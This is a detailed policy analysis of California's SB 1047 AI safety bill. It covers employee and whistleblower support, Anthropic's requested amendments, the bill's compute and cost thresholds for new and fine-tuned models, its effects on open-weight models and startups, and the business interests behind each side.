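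Saunders and Kokotajlo's *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers on SB1047* (2024) made the fullest case for these protections. William Saunders had worked on OpenAI's technical staff and Daniel Kokotajlo on its policy staff, and both had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop its systems safely. They wrote that when they left, OpenAI demanded that they give up the right ever to criticise it or risk losing millions of dollars in equity. They also alleged that it had released GPT-4 in India in breach of its own safety procedures and had fired a colleague partly for raising security concerns.

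They conceded that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, which they attributed to the weakness of the models at the time. They argued that a company that broke its own rules when little was at stake might do so again when much more was. The public would learn of it only if the rules were published and employees could report a breach. SB 1047 provided for both. It protected disclosures only to government officials, which limited the risk to trade secrets.

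Saunders and Kokotajlo also answered the argument for federal rules. They pointed out that California did not have to wait for Congress, which could override the state's law whenever it passed its own. They also noted that developers had already accepted most of the bill's requirements in voluntary commitments to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. The main difference was that the bill would make developers show that they were keeping those commitments. This was a fair challenge to OpenAI, their former employer, which had made such commitments and opposed the bill. But the commitments may still have been unsuitable as law, since a company can revise a flawed voluntary policy more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

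The largest group of employees to support the bill did so on 9 September, when it was on Newsom's desk. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a statement in support. They wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for companies to test for severe harms and put reasonable safeguards in place, and called the bill "a meaningful step forward".

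The claim that testing was feasible mattered most. Opponents had argued that nobody could foresee what people would do with a general-purpose model and that auditors had no agreed benchmarks, but people from the companies that would have had to do the testing thought it could be done. They did not claim that tests would find every danger, and the bill did not require that.

The signers included Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who had worked at Google; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI; and Rob Keele, the head of legal at xAI. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* put the total at 113 and cited a San Francisco Standard breakdown showing that 37 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill.

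| Employer opposed to SB 1047 | Employees who signed in support |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 19 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 3 |

The headline about a rebellion therefore applies to only about a third of the signers. The others had left those companies or worked for developers, such as Anthropic and xAI, that had not publicly opposed the bill. Some people signed anonymously, but Tech.co did not say how many.

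Even so, 37 is far more than the five people who signed the public request for a veto as employees of Meta, Google or OpenAI. The comparison is imperfect, because the veto letter was aimed at the whole industry, and employees who agreed with their company's position had little reason to sign anything. Signing in support also carried more risk. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to departing employees' equity only after a public outcry, and people who depended on the company for their pay had reason to be careful.

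The signers were still a small part of these companies' workforces. Several of the best known, including Olah, Leike and Saunders, had specialised in AI safety. They knew the subject better than most of their colleagues, but they had also chosen the work because they took the danger seriously. A law requiring more safety testing would also have raised the standing of their field.

The blog Astral Codex Ten reported that Californians favoured SB 1047 by 62 percent to 25, with strong support among tech workers, in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on. A press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, went further and described tech workers as more likely than the general public to support the bill. Both accounts come from the bill's supporters. Most poll respondents also know a bill only from the pollster's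 description, whereas the lab employees had reason to know what SB 1047's duties would involve.

### What Anthropic asked for in July

Anthropic, which would have had to comply with SB 1047, wrote to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly's appropriations committee, on 23 July that it did not support the bill "in its current form" (Anthropic, 2024). It agreed with the bill's aims and doubted that private companies had enough incentive to manage catastrophic risks without regulation. But it wanted legislators to cut the bill down to a "safety core" that would require developers to have a safety protocol and be honest with the public about it, and give them a reason to make it work.

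Anthropic mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement. Under the draft, the state could have sued a developer for large penalties because its safety protocol was inadequate, even if nobody had been hurt. A new Frontier Model Division would have issued guidance that developers had to consider. Anthropic thought officials with no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong precautions. It cited its experience with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more dangerous. Senior staff had spent months drafting the policy but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product.

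Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A developer of a model that cost more than $100 million to train would have to publish a safety protocol, but the state would not dictate its contents. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the developer failed to publish or follow a protocol, lied about it, or created an imminent risk of catastrophe. If a weak protocol materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

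If a developer's protocol didn't test whether its model could help with biological weapons, the July draft would have let the state sue over the omission. Under Anthropic's plan, the state usually could not have acted if the company described its protocol honestly and followed it. If an attacker later used the model to start an epidemic, a court hearing a lawsuit over the harm would compare the protocol with best practice and consider whether the missing test had contributed. The prospect of such a lawsuit was supposed to make the developer run the test before releasing the model.

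In the same letter, Anthropic explained why it thought developers should share responsibility. It argued that no court would blame a laptop maker because a terrorist used its product to plan an attack, since the maker could not realistically have prevented it. An AI developer, however, can train its model to refuse to take part in destructive acts. This is a direct answer to Anjney Midha's comparison of models to databases, from a company that trains such models. It is most convincing for closed models, because people who download an open-weight model can try to remove its safeguards.

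A well-known weakness of deterrence through liability is that a company can't pay more than it has. An attack that killed thousands of people could lead to claims larger than a developer's value. Beyond that point, further damage costs the company nothing, so it has too little reason to prevent it. Anthropic expected its plan to appeal to "honest skeptics of catastrophic risk", who could skip precautions "at their own peril", but most of the peril would fall on other people. In its August letter, Anthropic partly addressed this problem by suggesting that regulation of insurance, or private regulators with an incentive to prevent catastrophes, could also encourage good protocols.

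### What the August amendments changed

SB 1047 became stricter in June before it was softened in August. An earlier draft had let developers avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, before training, that a model would have no hazardous capabilities. The Assembly privacy committee removed this exemption and made outside audits compulsory. From 2028, developers would have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor to release a covered model. Anthropic wrote its July letter after these changes.

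The appropriations committee passed the bill with Wiener's amendments in mid-August. The amendments removed the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, changed the standard to reasonable care, and narrowed the scope for enforcement before harm occurred. Anthropic had requested fifteen changes in July, six major and nine minor. The table compares twelve of them with the final bill.

| Anthropic's request | Result in the final bill |
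|---|---|
| Let courts consider the quality of the protocol when judging reasonable care | Met |
| Remove criminal penalties such as perjury | Met |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Met, but the Government Operations Agency took over some of its powers |
| Have developers publish a redacted protocol instead of filing it with the state | Partly met: developers had to publish a redacted protocol, but also to send a copy to the attorney general |
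| Limit enforcement before harm to missing or dishonest protocols and imminent catastrophe | Partly met: penalties based on training cost required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions remained widely available |
| Cover a fine-tuned model only above $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Partly met: the bill adopted the $10 million figure but not the percentage |
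| Drop identity checks on large cloud customers | Not met |
| Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Not met |
| Leave contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Not met |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Not met |
| Remove the open-ended category from the definition of critical harm | Not met |
| Relax the demand that outsiders be able to repeat a developer's tests | Not met |

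The other three requests concerned a rule on uniform prices for models and computing, a clause that might have prevented outside testing, and court orders to delete a model. Anthropic wanted courts to order a developer to lock away a few well-secured copies instead of destroying an expensive model. It repeated none of these requests in its August letter.

Wiener gave Anthropic most of what it wanted on enforcement, which was central to its argument, but much less on the detailed obligations. This helps explain why the company changed its assessment even though it counted many of its requests as unmet. Some of those unmet requests would have made the bill less effective at finding problems. For example, an employee who discovered a dangerous capability that their company's protocol did not mention might have had no protection under Anthropic's version.

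The deadline for reporting incidents was harder to judge. Anthropic argued from experience that a 72-hour deadline would distract the people dealing with an emergency. But with a 15-day deadline, the state might not learn for two weeks that someone had stolen a model's weights. A brief early notice followed by a full report could have met both concerns, but neither the bill nor Anthropic's letter proposed this.

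### A favourable assessment short of an endorsement

On 21 August, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the new bill was "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He believed its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he said Anthropic was not certain of this. He thought companies like his could manage the burden of compliance.

Anthropic thought SB 1047's greatest benefit would be making developers honest about their safety protocols. Several leading companies had adopted such protocols voluntarily, but others had not, and some had been vague about theirs. Nothing specifically prevented a company from misleading the public about its protocol or test results. The bill would have required every covered developer to have a protocol and tell the truth about it, which Amodei described as a major improvement with "very little downside".

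He also welcomed the link between a developer's protocol and its liability, because it would reward companies for finding out which precautions worked. Without that incentive, he warned, a company could publish a very weak protocol and risk nothing worse than public disapproval. On this point Anthropic wanted more than transparency, although in July it had tried to limit the state's power to punish.

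Amodei's first remaining doubt was that the state's guidance might become compulsory in practice if auditors began to measure companies against it. He thought this unlikely, but found the text ambiguous. The Government Operations Agency could issue only non-binding guidance on protocols, but it could set binding requirements for auditors. Developers had to undergo the audits, though they did not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The auditors would also have checked compliance with the whole bill, including its general duty of reasonable care.

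His other main doubt was about the attorney general's power to seek injunctions. He also repeated the company's complaints about the rules on whistleblowers, incident reports and checks on cloud customers. He wrote that these burdens would probably be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint and focused on catastrophic risks.

Newspapers and advocates often shortened Anthropic's position to "support". Tech.co wrote that the bill had Anthropic's support, and Astral Codex Ten that the company "ultimately came out in support". The bill's sponsors were more careful, reporting only that Anthropic believed the bill was good on balance. Amodei set out arguments for and against the bill to inform the governor's decision, but did not ask him to sign it. In July the company had promised its support only if legislators made all the changes it had requested, and otherwise reserved the right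 to decide. Legislators did not make all of them, so the promise did not apply.

Anthropic's letter is good evidence against the claim that the final bill was unworkable for large developers. The company expected the bill to cover it, had already used a similar protocol in two major product launches, and judged that it could comply. The letter is weaker evidence about smaller companies or those that publish open models, because Anthropic was neither.

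### Criticism of Anthropic from both sides

The bill's supporters thought Anthropic had done too little. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous sources among them, said the company had "dithered" over the earlier version. Saunders and Kokotajlo preferred Anthropic's approach to OpenAI's because Anthropic had named its concerns, asked for changes and then reassessed the bill. But they disagreed with some of the changes it requested. They did not say which, but Anthropic's attempt to narrow whistleblower protections is likely one of them, given their emphasis on whistleblowers.

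The Nation (2024) reported that Anthropic also belonged to TechNet, a trade group that opposed the bill. OpenAI and Google were members too. TechNet had registered its opposition by June, so Anthropic was negotiating over SB 1047 while belonging to a group that lobbied against it. Membership doesn't prove that Anthropic agreed with TechNet, since companies join such groups for many reasons, but it did allow the company's name and fees to support both positions.

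The bill's critics suspected instead that Anthropic wanted rules that would hold back its competitors. Fortune (2024) listed it with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Meta among the developers that critics expected to benefit from regulatory capture. The July letter only partly supports this suspicion. Anthropic did ask for a law modelled on a policy it already had, but it also wanted the state to be able to raise the general threshold over time, which could have left more of its competitors outside the law.

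Amodei blamed the bill's supporters for some of the opposition. He thought that until very late they had given too little attention to burdens that did nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The perjury penalty lends his view some support, since it gave opponents their most alarming claim and Wiener eventually dropped it. But opponents kept campaigning after the August amendments, so an earlier concession might not have won many of them over. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it wrote that "prescriptive technical mandates" had "plagued" SB 1047, a harsher judgement than the one Amodei had sent to Newsom.

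## Would SB 1047 have reached startups and open models?

SB 1047 would have placed no duties on ordinary startups, because they do not spend $100 million on computing for one model or $10 million on adapting someone else's. Its effect on open-weight models is less clear. The bill would have allowed them but held the original developer responsible for versions that other people modified, giving companies such as Meta a reason to keep their most capable models closed.

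### Two tests for a new model

SB 1047 would have covered a new model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer itself would have made a reasonable estimate of the cost, using cloud prices when training began.

In July 2024, SB 1047's two tests, 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, covered almost the same models. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist, put the price of 10^26 operations at roughly $100 million in Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. As computing got cheaper, the cost test would have become the stricter of the two. If the price halved, 10^26 operations would cost $50 million, and a developer would have to use 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. If the price halved again, the figure would rise to 4 × 10^26. Cheaper computing would therefore take models out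 of the bill, while the minimum spending for coverage would stay at $100 million, adjusted for inflation.

Regulators could have changed the bill's compute threshold but not its $100 million cost test. If 10^26 operations cost $50 million, lowering the threshold to 10^25 would have added no models, since the smaller runs would fail the cost test too. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection saw a danger that models of that size might prove harmful after they had become cheap to train. Lee went further in Understanding AI, suggesting that the cost test might leave the bill "toothless" if developers never needed to spend $100 million on a frontier model.

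Opponents' fears were more justified under an earlier draft. The version the Senate passed in May covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024. As algorithms improved, the performance test would have covered cheaper models every year. By early June Wiener had dropped it and added the $100 million test. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, complained in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this change "severely weakens" it.

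### Did startups spend that much?

In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" and said that early-stage AI startups' training costs "routinely exceed" it. It cited a newspaper article about startups' fundraising as evidence, and added that several companies in its own portfolio had received well over $100 million to pay for training.

The bill counted the computing used to train a single model, and the money a company has raised is a poor measure of that. A startup that spent $200 million training five models at $40 million each would have had no covered model. Companies also spend heavily on salaries, serving customers, and experiments that never become products. Most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and other research, not final training runs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip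 Users explorer*.

Estimates for individual models also contradict the firm. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training took 10^25 operations for Inflection-2, from the startup Inflection, and about 2.1 × 10^25 for Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral. At Lee's price, those runs would have cost around $10 million and $21 million. Amodei said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If Anthropic could build a leading model for less than half the threshold, early-stage startups were not routinely exceeding it.

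Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would soon cover small companies as training compute grew. It wrote that compute was growing 4.1 times a year and that at least three existing models exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, so the number of covered models would probably triple within a year. But 3 × 10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a covered model. The firm's three examples, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and Llama 3.1 405B, were new models, which the bill covered only above 10^26 operations. None of them passed that threshold, so the firm based its forecast on models the bill did not cover.

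The firm's other figures, fewer than 10 models in 2021 and more than 40 in 2023, came from Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models*. Both figures cover models trained with more than 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the bill's threshold.

Growth in training compute also comes largely from growth in spending. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects in its central case that compute for the largest training runs will grow 4.6-fold a year and investment in the hardware for them about threefold. Better hardware and longer runs account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. A startup that spends $10 million on training every year gets more compute each year but never comes under the bill. One that triples its spending every year reaches $270 million in the fourth year and is covered, but by then it is spending like a large developer.

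The firm cited Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years at little extra cost. That trend counts against the firm's conclusion, because cheaper computing would have let a developer use more operations before spending $100 million. The firm also compared the bill to export controls from the 1990s that restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern phone. Those rules set a limit on performance alone, as the Senate's May version partly did. By August the bill had a cost test to prevent the same result.

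The letter was right that SB 1047 did not exempt startups as such. SB 53 later reduced this problem by adding a revenue test.

### Fine-tuning an existing model

Andreessen Horowitz had a better case on fine-tuning. Wiener had told the firm that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the text of 3 July also covered any model made by using at least 3 × 10^25 operations to fine-tune a covered model, whatever the cost. At Lee's price, that much computing cost about $30 million. That cost would have fallen with the price of computing, and from 2027 the proposed Frontier Model Division could also have lowered the compute threshold. The firm's complaint that this gave regulators too much discretion was right about fine-tuning but not about new models, because the $100 million test protected those.

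The August amendments also required the fine-tuning to cost more than $10 million, and regulators could not have changed that figure. The table shows the minimum a company could have spent on computing and still been covered, if the state had not changed the compute thresholds.

| Price of 10^26 operations | New model | Fine-tuned model, July draft | Fine-tuned model, final bill |
|---|---|---|---|
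| $100 million | $100 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| $50 million | $100 million | $15 million | $15 million |
| $25 million | $100 million | $7.5 million | $10 million |
| $10 million | $100 million | $3 million | $10 million |

The fine-tuning rule applied only if the original model was covered. No public model was covered in mid-2024, so a startup adapting Llama 3.1 would not have triggered it. The rule would have mattered only after someone published the weights of a covered model.

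Suppose Meta had done so, and a startup spent $500,000 adapting that model to read medical records. At mid-2024 prices, that would buy 5 × 10^23 operations, a sixtieth of the threshold, and the startup would have no duties under either version of the bill. If computing became sixty times cheaper, the startup could have become a covered developer under the July draft, but under the final bill that would have required a new law.

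A second startup spends $15 million, which is enough to meet the cost test. At mid-2024 prices, that buys 1.5 × 10^25 operations, only half the compute threshold, so this startup is also exempt. If the price halves, the same budget buys 3 × 10^25 operations, and the startup becomes a developer under the bill, with all of a developer's duties. Supporters often left out the compute test. Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* described the rule as covering anyone who spent $10 million or more on fine-tuning an expensive enough model, which made the bill sound stricter than it was. Still, falling prices could have brought a well-funded startup under the bill within a few years.

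### Who answered for modified copies

SB 1047 placed its duties on the developer, meaning whoever had trained the original model or fine-tuned it above the threshold. The supporters' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* stated that a person who used less than $10 million of computing for fine-tuning "is not a developer and has no obligations under the bill". Andreessen Horowitz wrongly claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way will be subject to the law". The firm correctly pointed out that the bill set no minimum size for a "covered model derivative", a term that included exact copies, lightly modified copies and copies combined with other software, but making a derivative did not in itself make someone a developer.

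In the first example, Meta, not the startup, would have had to consider what the startup's version might do. Meta could not have passed this responsibility on through its licence, because the final bill voided any contract that shifted liability to someone in exchange for access to a model.

The rule protected startups by putting the burden on whoever published the model. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which supported the bill, doubted that publishers could meet it. The committee wrote that a developer would have to guarantee a model's safety against fine-tuning that used nearly a third as much computing as the original training, and added, "It is not clear that this is possible." According to leaked figures, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, or word fragments. OpenAI reported that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on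 only 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens, or one for every 65 million used to train GPT-4.

The August amendments also introduced an apparent drafting error. In the California Legislature's final text, a fine-tuned copy below the compute threshold counts as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, Meta would have been responsible for the $15 million version at mid-2024 prices but not for the $500,000 one. The law-firm blog Inside Global Tech read the clause as covering only fine-tuning above both thresholds, while the supporters' summary counted any modified version as a derivative.

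A court would have had to decide, but the literal reading would not have helped Meta much because the bill separately required developers to test for the risks of later modification. It defined modification to include any fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards.

### Would developers have withheld open models?

The bill's direct duties would have applied to almost no startups, but many startups depended on open models from larger companies. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, published in July 2024, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well below the threshold, but its successors might have reached it. Lee argued in Understanding AI that if Meta were held responsible for copies whose safeguards other people had removed, its lawyers might decide that the only safe course was not to publish.

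Opponents made the same prediction more confidently. Rob Sherman, a Meta vice president, told lawmakers that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses", according to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2024). Dean Ball, a policy writer, argued in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is amended* that the bill's liability rules would make open frontier models difficult or impossible in the future.

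*What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), from the research company Answer.AI, explained why a rule on releasing models falls mainly on open developers. Releasing a model means publishing its weights, while deploying it means running it inside a product. Large companies mostly deploy models without releasing them, so the article proposed regulating only deployment.

SB 1047 covered both open and closed models and, on paper, treated them alike. But the same standard of care might have let a closed developer release a model and stopped an open developer from releasing an equally capable one. Suppose both models could help with a cyberattack once someone removed the safeguards. The closed developer could watch for misuse, block accounts and fix weaknesses after release, while the open developer could do none of this for copies that other people run. Answer.AI's proposal would avoid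 this unequal treatment, but it would place no duty on a company that published a dangerous model for others to use.

In *Big Tech Is Very Afraid of a Very Modest AI Safety Bill*, the legal scholar Lessig (2024) rejected the claim by several members of Congress that the bill would hold the original developer liable when someone else misused its technology. He wrote that misuse alone created no liability, because the developer must also have failed to take reasonable care against mass casualties or comparable harm. He added that open-source programmers have long used licences to disclaim liability for ordinary economic losses, but that no other industry may sell a product that creates unreasonable risks of catastrophe without being held responsible.

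Lessig was right about liability. The final bill also excluded harm that the developer's release did not materially enable. Meta could therefore have stripped the safeguards from its own model, tested the result, and published the model if it added little to what an attacker could already do. But Lessig went too far when he wrote that nothing in the bill would "restrict access" to open models. The bill banned releasing anything that posed an unreasonable risk, which for an open model could have meant never publishing the weights.

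Mowshowitz accepted this consequence. "If SB 1047 stops them, that's a sign that they should have been stopped," he told Lee. This is persuasive for a model that would help someone start an epidemic, but less so for one that helps attackers break into computer networks and helps many more people defend them. Lee was unsure whether a court would have counted those benefits in Meta's favour. The August change to "reasonable care" strengthened Meta's position, because courts in negligence cases commonly weigh a product's usefulness against its risks. Even so, a cautious company might have held back a model that a court would have allowed. The threat in Sherman's letter was credible because Meta was already withholding a model from the European Union, although Meta was also trying to defeat the bill.

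Wiener said he had amended the bill to protect open source, citing an advisory council and a seat on the board overseeing the regulator. These gave open-source developers a voice but did not exempt any of their models.

### What the shutdown rule required after release

Opponents said the bill would force developers to build a "kill switch" into open models. Wiener replied that the shutdown rule covered only models under the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that the July draft included this limit for derivatives but not for covered models themselves, and concluded that developers would need to be able to shut down models they no longer controlled.

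The firm had found a gap in the wording but overlooked another definition. The July text counted even an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, and developers had to be able to shut down only the derivatives they controlled, so the requirement did not reach copies that other people had downloaded. The August amendments added the missing words and ended the dispute. Once a developer had published its weights, it had to be able to stop only its own training and the copies it ran.

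The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that a developer could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran the model, so the rule did not require special code inside the model either. A company can switch off its servers without putting a backdoor in the model, which answers the firm's warning that hackers could exploit kill switches much as they exploit backdoors in encryption.

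Lessig compared the rule to requiring circuit breakers in an electrical grid, and argued that it would make companies more willing to build on open models. The comparison works only for models that their developers host, because the bill did not apply the rule to downloaded weights.

Startups that relied on closed models had more reason to worry about shutdown because, as Andreessen Horowitz noted, they could suddenly lose access if the attorney general obtained an order against their supplier. A startup running an open model on its own machines would have been safer, so the shutdown rule would have given startups a reason to prefer open models.

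### Models above the thresholds since 2024

Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have passed 10^26 operations. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of such public models at two in April. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models above 10^25 operations and estimated that two of them exceeded 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26. The actual number may be higher, because Epoch AI gave no figure for several models from OpenAI and Google.

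The cost test could have shortened this list. At Lee's 2024 price, Claude Opus 4 would have cost $150 million to train and come under the bill. If the price had halved by the time Anthropic began training the model, it would have cost $75 million and fallen outside the bill. The bill would have covered Grok-3 at either price.

None of the open-weight models on the list had an estimate above 10^26. The estimate for Llama 4 Behemoth, Meta's largest model then in training, was about 5.2 × 10^25, roughly half the threshold. SB 1047 would therefore not have restricted any open model on the list, although it might have influenced what companies planned to release later.

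The numbers have probably risen quickly since. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that about 30 notable models (plausibly from about 10 to 80) would exceed 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecast 81 by the end of 2028. Both projections leave out the cost test, so they overstate how many models SB 1047 would have covered.

More models need not mean many more companies, because one developer can train several. Epoch AI counted five developers at the frontier of AI computing in late 2025, including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (listed under its later name, SpaceXAI). OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, or 500 times the bill's threshold for a single model. Even Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 operations includes none from Imbue, the startup that had expected it might train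 a covered model.

Of the companies above the threshold, xAI, which Musk founded in 2023, was the closest to a startup. It passed 10^26 operations within two years, so Andreessen Horowitz was right that a very young company could come under the bill. But at Lee's price for computing, Grok-3 cost about $460 million, and few founders could spend that much on one model.

Some of the strongest models may have needed less computing power to train. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI used more data in the initial training of Grok 4, the successor to Grok-3, than any other developer had used for a model. Testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4, which were smaller. Developers had put more of their computing power into experiments that made training more efficient. If that continued, SB 1047's thresholds would have been more likely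 to miss a dangerous model than to catch a small company.

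## Did business interests predict the sides?

Business interests predicted most of the opposition to SB 1047 but little of the support. Most large developers that expected the bill to cover them opposed it, as did investors and founders who relied on open models. But Anthropic, Elon Musk and the startup Imbue favoured it to varying degrees, even though their companies faced duties under the bill or might have faced them later.

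### What each interest predicts

Direct costs are the simplest interest to test. Under SB 1047, a company that trained a covered model would have had to pay for tests, audits and lawyers, and the attorney general could have sued it. If direct costs had determined the sides, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI would all have opposed the bill, and ordinary startups would have been indifferent.

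If business interests predicted the sides, opposition should have extended to startups that relied on open models, and to their investors. Understanding AI explained that many startups use open-weight models because they can't afford to train their own. Those startups and their investors would have lost out if Meta had stopped publishing its best models. Startups that bought access to closed models had less to lose from such a change.

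The theory of regulatory capture leads to the opposite prediction for large developers. If the bill would have hurt small competitors more than big ones, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic should have welcomed it.

The table compares these interests with the positions that companies and investors took. Several cases were chosen because business interests don't easily explain them, so the proportions do not represent the industry.

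| Actor | Would the bill have covered it? | Reliance on open models | Relevant business or holdings | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Probably | Low | Closed models | Opposed |
| Google | Probably | Low | Closed models, cloud computing | Opposed unless amended |
| Meta | Probably, for later Llama models | High, as a publisher | Open-weight models | Registered "concerns" and criticised the bill publicly |
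| Microsoft | Probably, at least as a cloud provider | Low | Cloud computing | Wrote to lawmakers and belonged to opposing trade groups |
| Anthropic | Yes, by its own account | Low | Closed models | Thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | Probably | Low | Its own models | Supported, as did its founder, Elon Musk |
| Andreessen Horowitz | No | High, through its companies | Nearly 100 AI developers, and a stake in OpenAI | Opposed |
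| Y Combinator | No | High, through its startups | Startups, and a stake in OpenAI | Opposed |
| Hugging Face | Unlikely | High | A platform for sharing open models | Asked for changes |
| Tulip Trials | No | High | A healthcare application | Asked for a veto |
| Imbue | Possibly later | Unclear | Its own models | Supported |
| Notion | No | None stated | An application built on other companies' models | Supported |

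Direct costs explain the positions in the first four rows, but not those of Anthropic or xAI. Reliance on open models explains the positions of Hugging Face, Tulip Trials and the two investors. Neither interest explains why Notion campaigned for the bill instead of remaining indifferent.

### What the investors owned

Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that it was "a leading investor in start-ups and open-source AI developers". AI startups accounted for 28 percent of the firm's deals in early 2024, up from 15 percent in 2021, according to the data company CB Insights' *I gotta feeling* (2024). Many of these companies were far from training a covered model, which would have required a $100 million training run. For example, the firm had joined a $10 million round for Udio, which generates music, and a $53 million round for Hippocratic AI, which builds language models for healthcare.

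Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator also held stakes in OpenAI, according to a 2024 Transformer report, and SB 1047 would probably have covered the company. The technology writer Gruber (2026) put Y Combinator's share at about 0.6 percent, citing an unnamed person who knew several OpenAI investors. A stake that size was worth more than $5 billion at OpenAI's May 2026 valuation, but OpenAI was worth far less when Y Combinator was fighting SB 1047. Failory, a website about startups, also lists xAI among Andreessen Horowitz's holdings, which would mean the firm had invested in large developers on both sides of the dispute.

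These stakes in OpenAI weaken the claim that the two investors spoke only for small companies. They don't show that OpenAI was the reason for the campaign, because the investors' startups also gave them a motive to oppose the bill. The stakes are also hard to reconcile with the capture theory. If SB 1047 had protected OpenAI from competitors, the two firms would have been opposing a bill that benefited one of their own investments.

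The way venture capital makes money helps explain why these investors fought a bill that would have covered so few companies. A fund usually earns most of its profit from a few investments that grow enormously. A rule that exempts 98 of 100 companies still matters to an investor if the other two produce most of the returns. But this business model did not always lead to opposition, since two smaller venture firms, Lionheart Ventures and Mythos Ventures, supported the bill.

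Some signers of the public veto letter had financial ties to these investors. Three worked for Andreessen Horowitz. Seven worked for Black Forest Labs, an image-model developer. Andreessen Horowitz had led that company's seed round that summer, and it had also backed Databricks, which two of the first three signers, Ion Stoica and Matei Zaharia, had co-founded. Mike Knoop's company, Zapier, had gone through Y Combinator. The *Open Letter* does not list investors in the signers' companies, so it cannot show how common such ties were among the 79 founders and chief executives who signed.

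A tie to an investor also doesn't show that the investor changed anyone's mind. Black Forest Labs published open-weight models, so it would have had reason to worry about SB 1047 whoever owned its shares. Fei-Fei Li's case is similar. The bill's congressional critics cited her article in *Fortune*, and Astral Codex Ten quoted a complaint that neither the article nor the politicians mentioned her billion-dollar startup, which Andreessen Horowitz had backed. Readers should have known about that investment, but Li also co-directed a Stanford institute whose researchers used open models. Bloomberg Law noted that Google and IBM helped fund the institute.

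### Did the large developers want the bill?

Opponents often described SB 1047 as a scheme by the largest AI companies. On the veto letter's website, the chief executive of Nous Research called the bill "an attempt at regulatory capture by powerful monopolies". Li told Bloomberg Law that the bill "might protect the Big Tech".

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, which made many people suspicious, according to Fortune. The suspicion had some basis. In written testimony quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, Altman called it "vital" that developers of the most powerful models meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release, and publication of the results. SB 1047 would have made much of this compulsory.

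OpenAI nevertheless opposed the bill in August 2024. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that biological, chemical and nuclear risks were matters of national security, and that federal agencies had the expertise to handle them. He wrote that states would weaken the federal effort if they competed for the same scarce specialists. He also warned that engineers would leave California. OpenAI did not claim that it could not comply or that compliance would cost too much.

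Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). That was slightly unfair, because Kwon had objected to the state's attorney general and a new state board overseeing safety protocols. But those objections were about who should regulate OpenAI, and Kwon named no test or safeguard that the company considered unreasonable.

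OpenAI could fairly say it had wanted national rules since 2023, but the federal bills it endorsed in its letter would have required much less of it than SB 1047. As OpenAI described them, one would have given congressional backing to the US AI Safety Institute, another would have widened access to research resources, and a third concerned education and the workforce. OpenAI also accepted that states could legislate on deepfakes and bias in hiring, and help build data centres and power plants. A company trying to avoid new liability would plausibly choose these positions, but so would one that sincerely thought the federal government should handle catastrophic risks.

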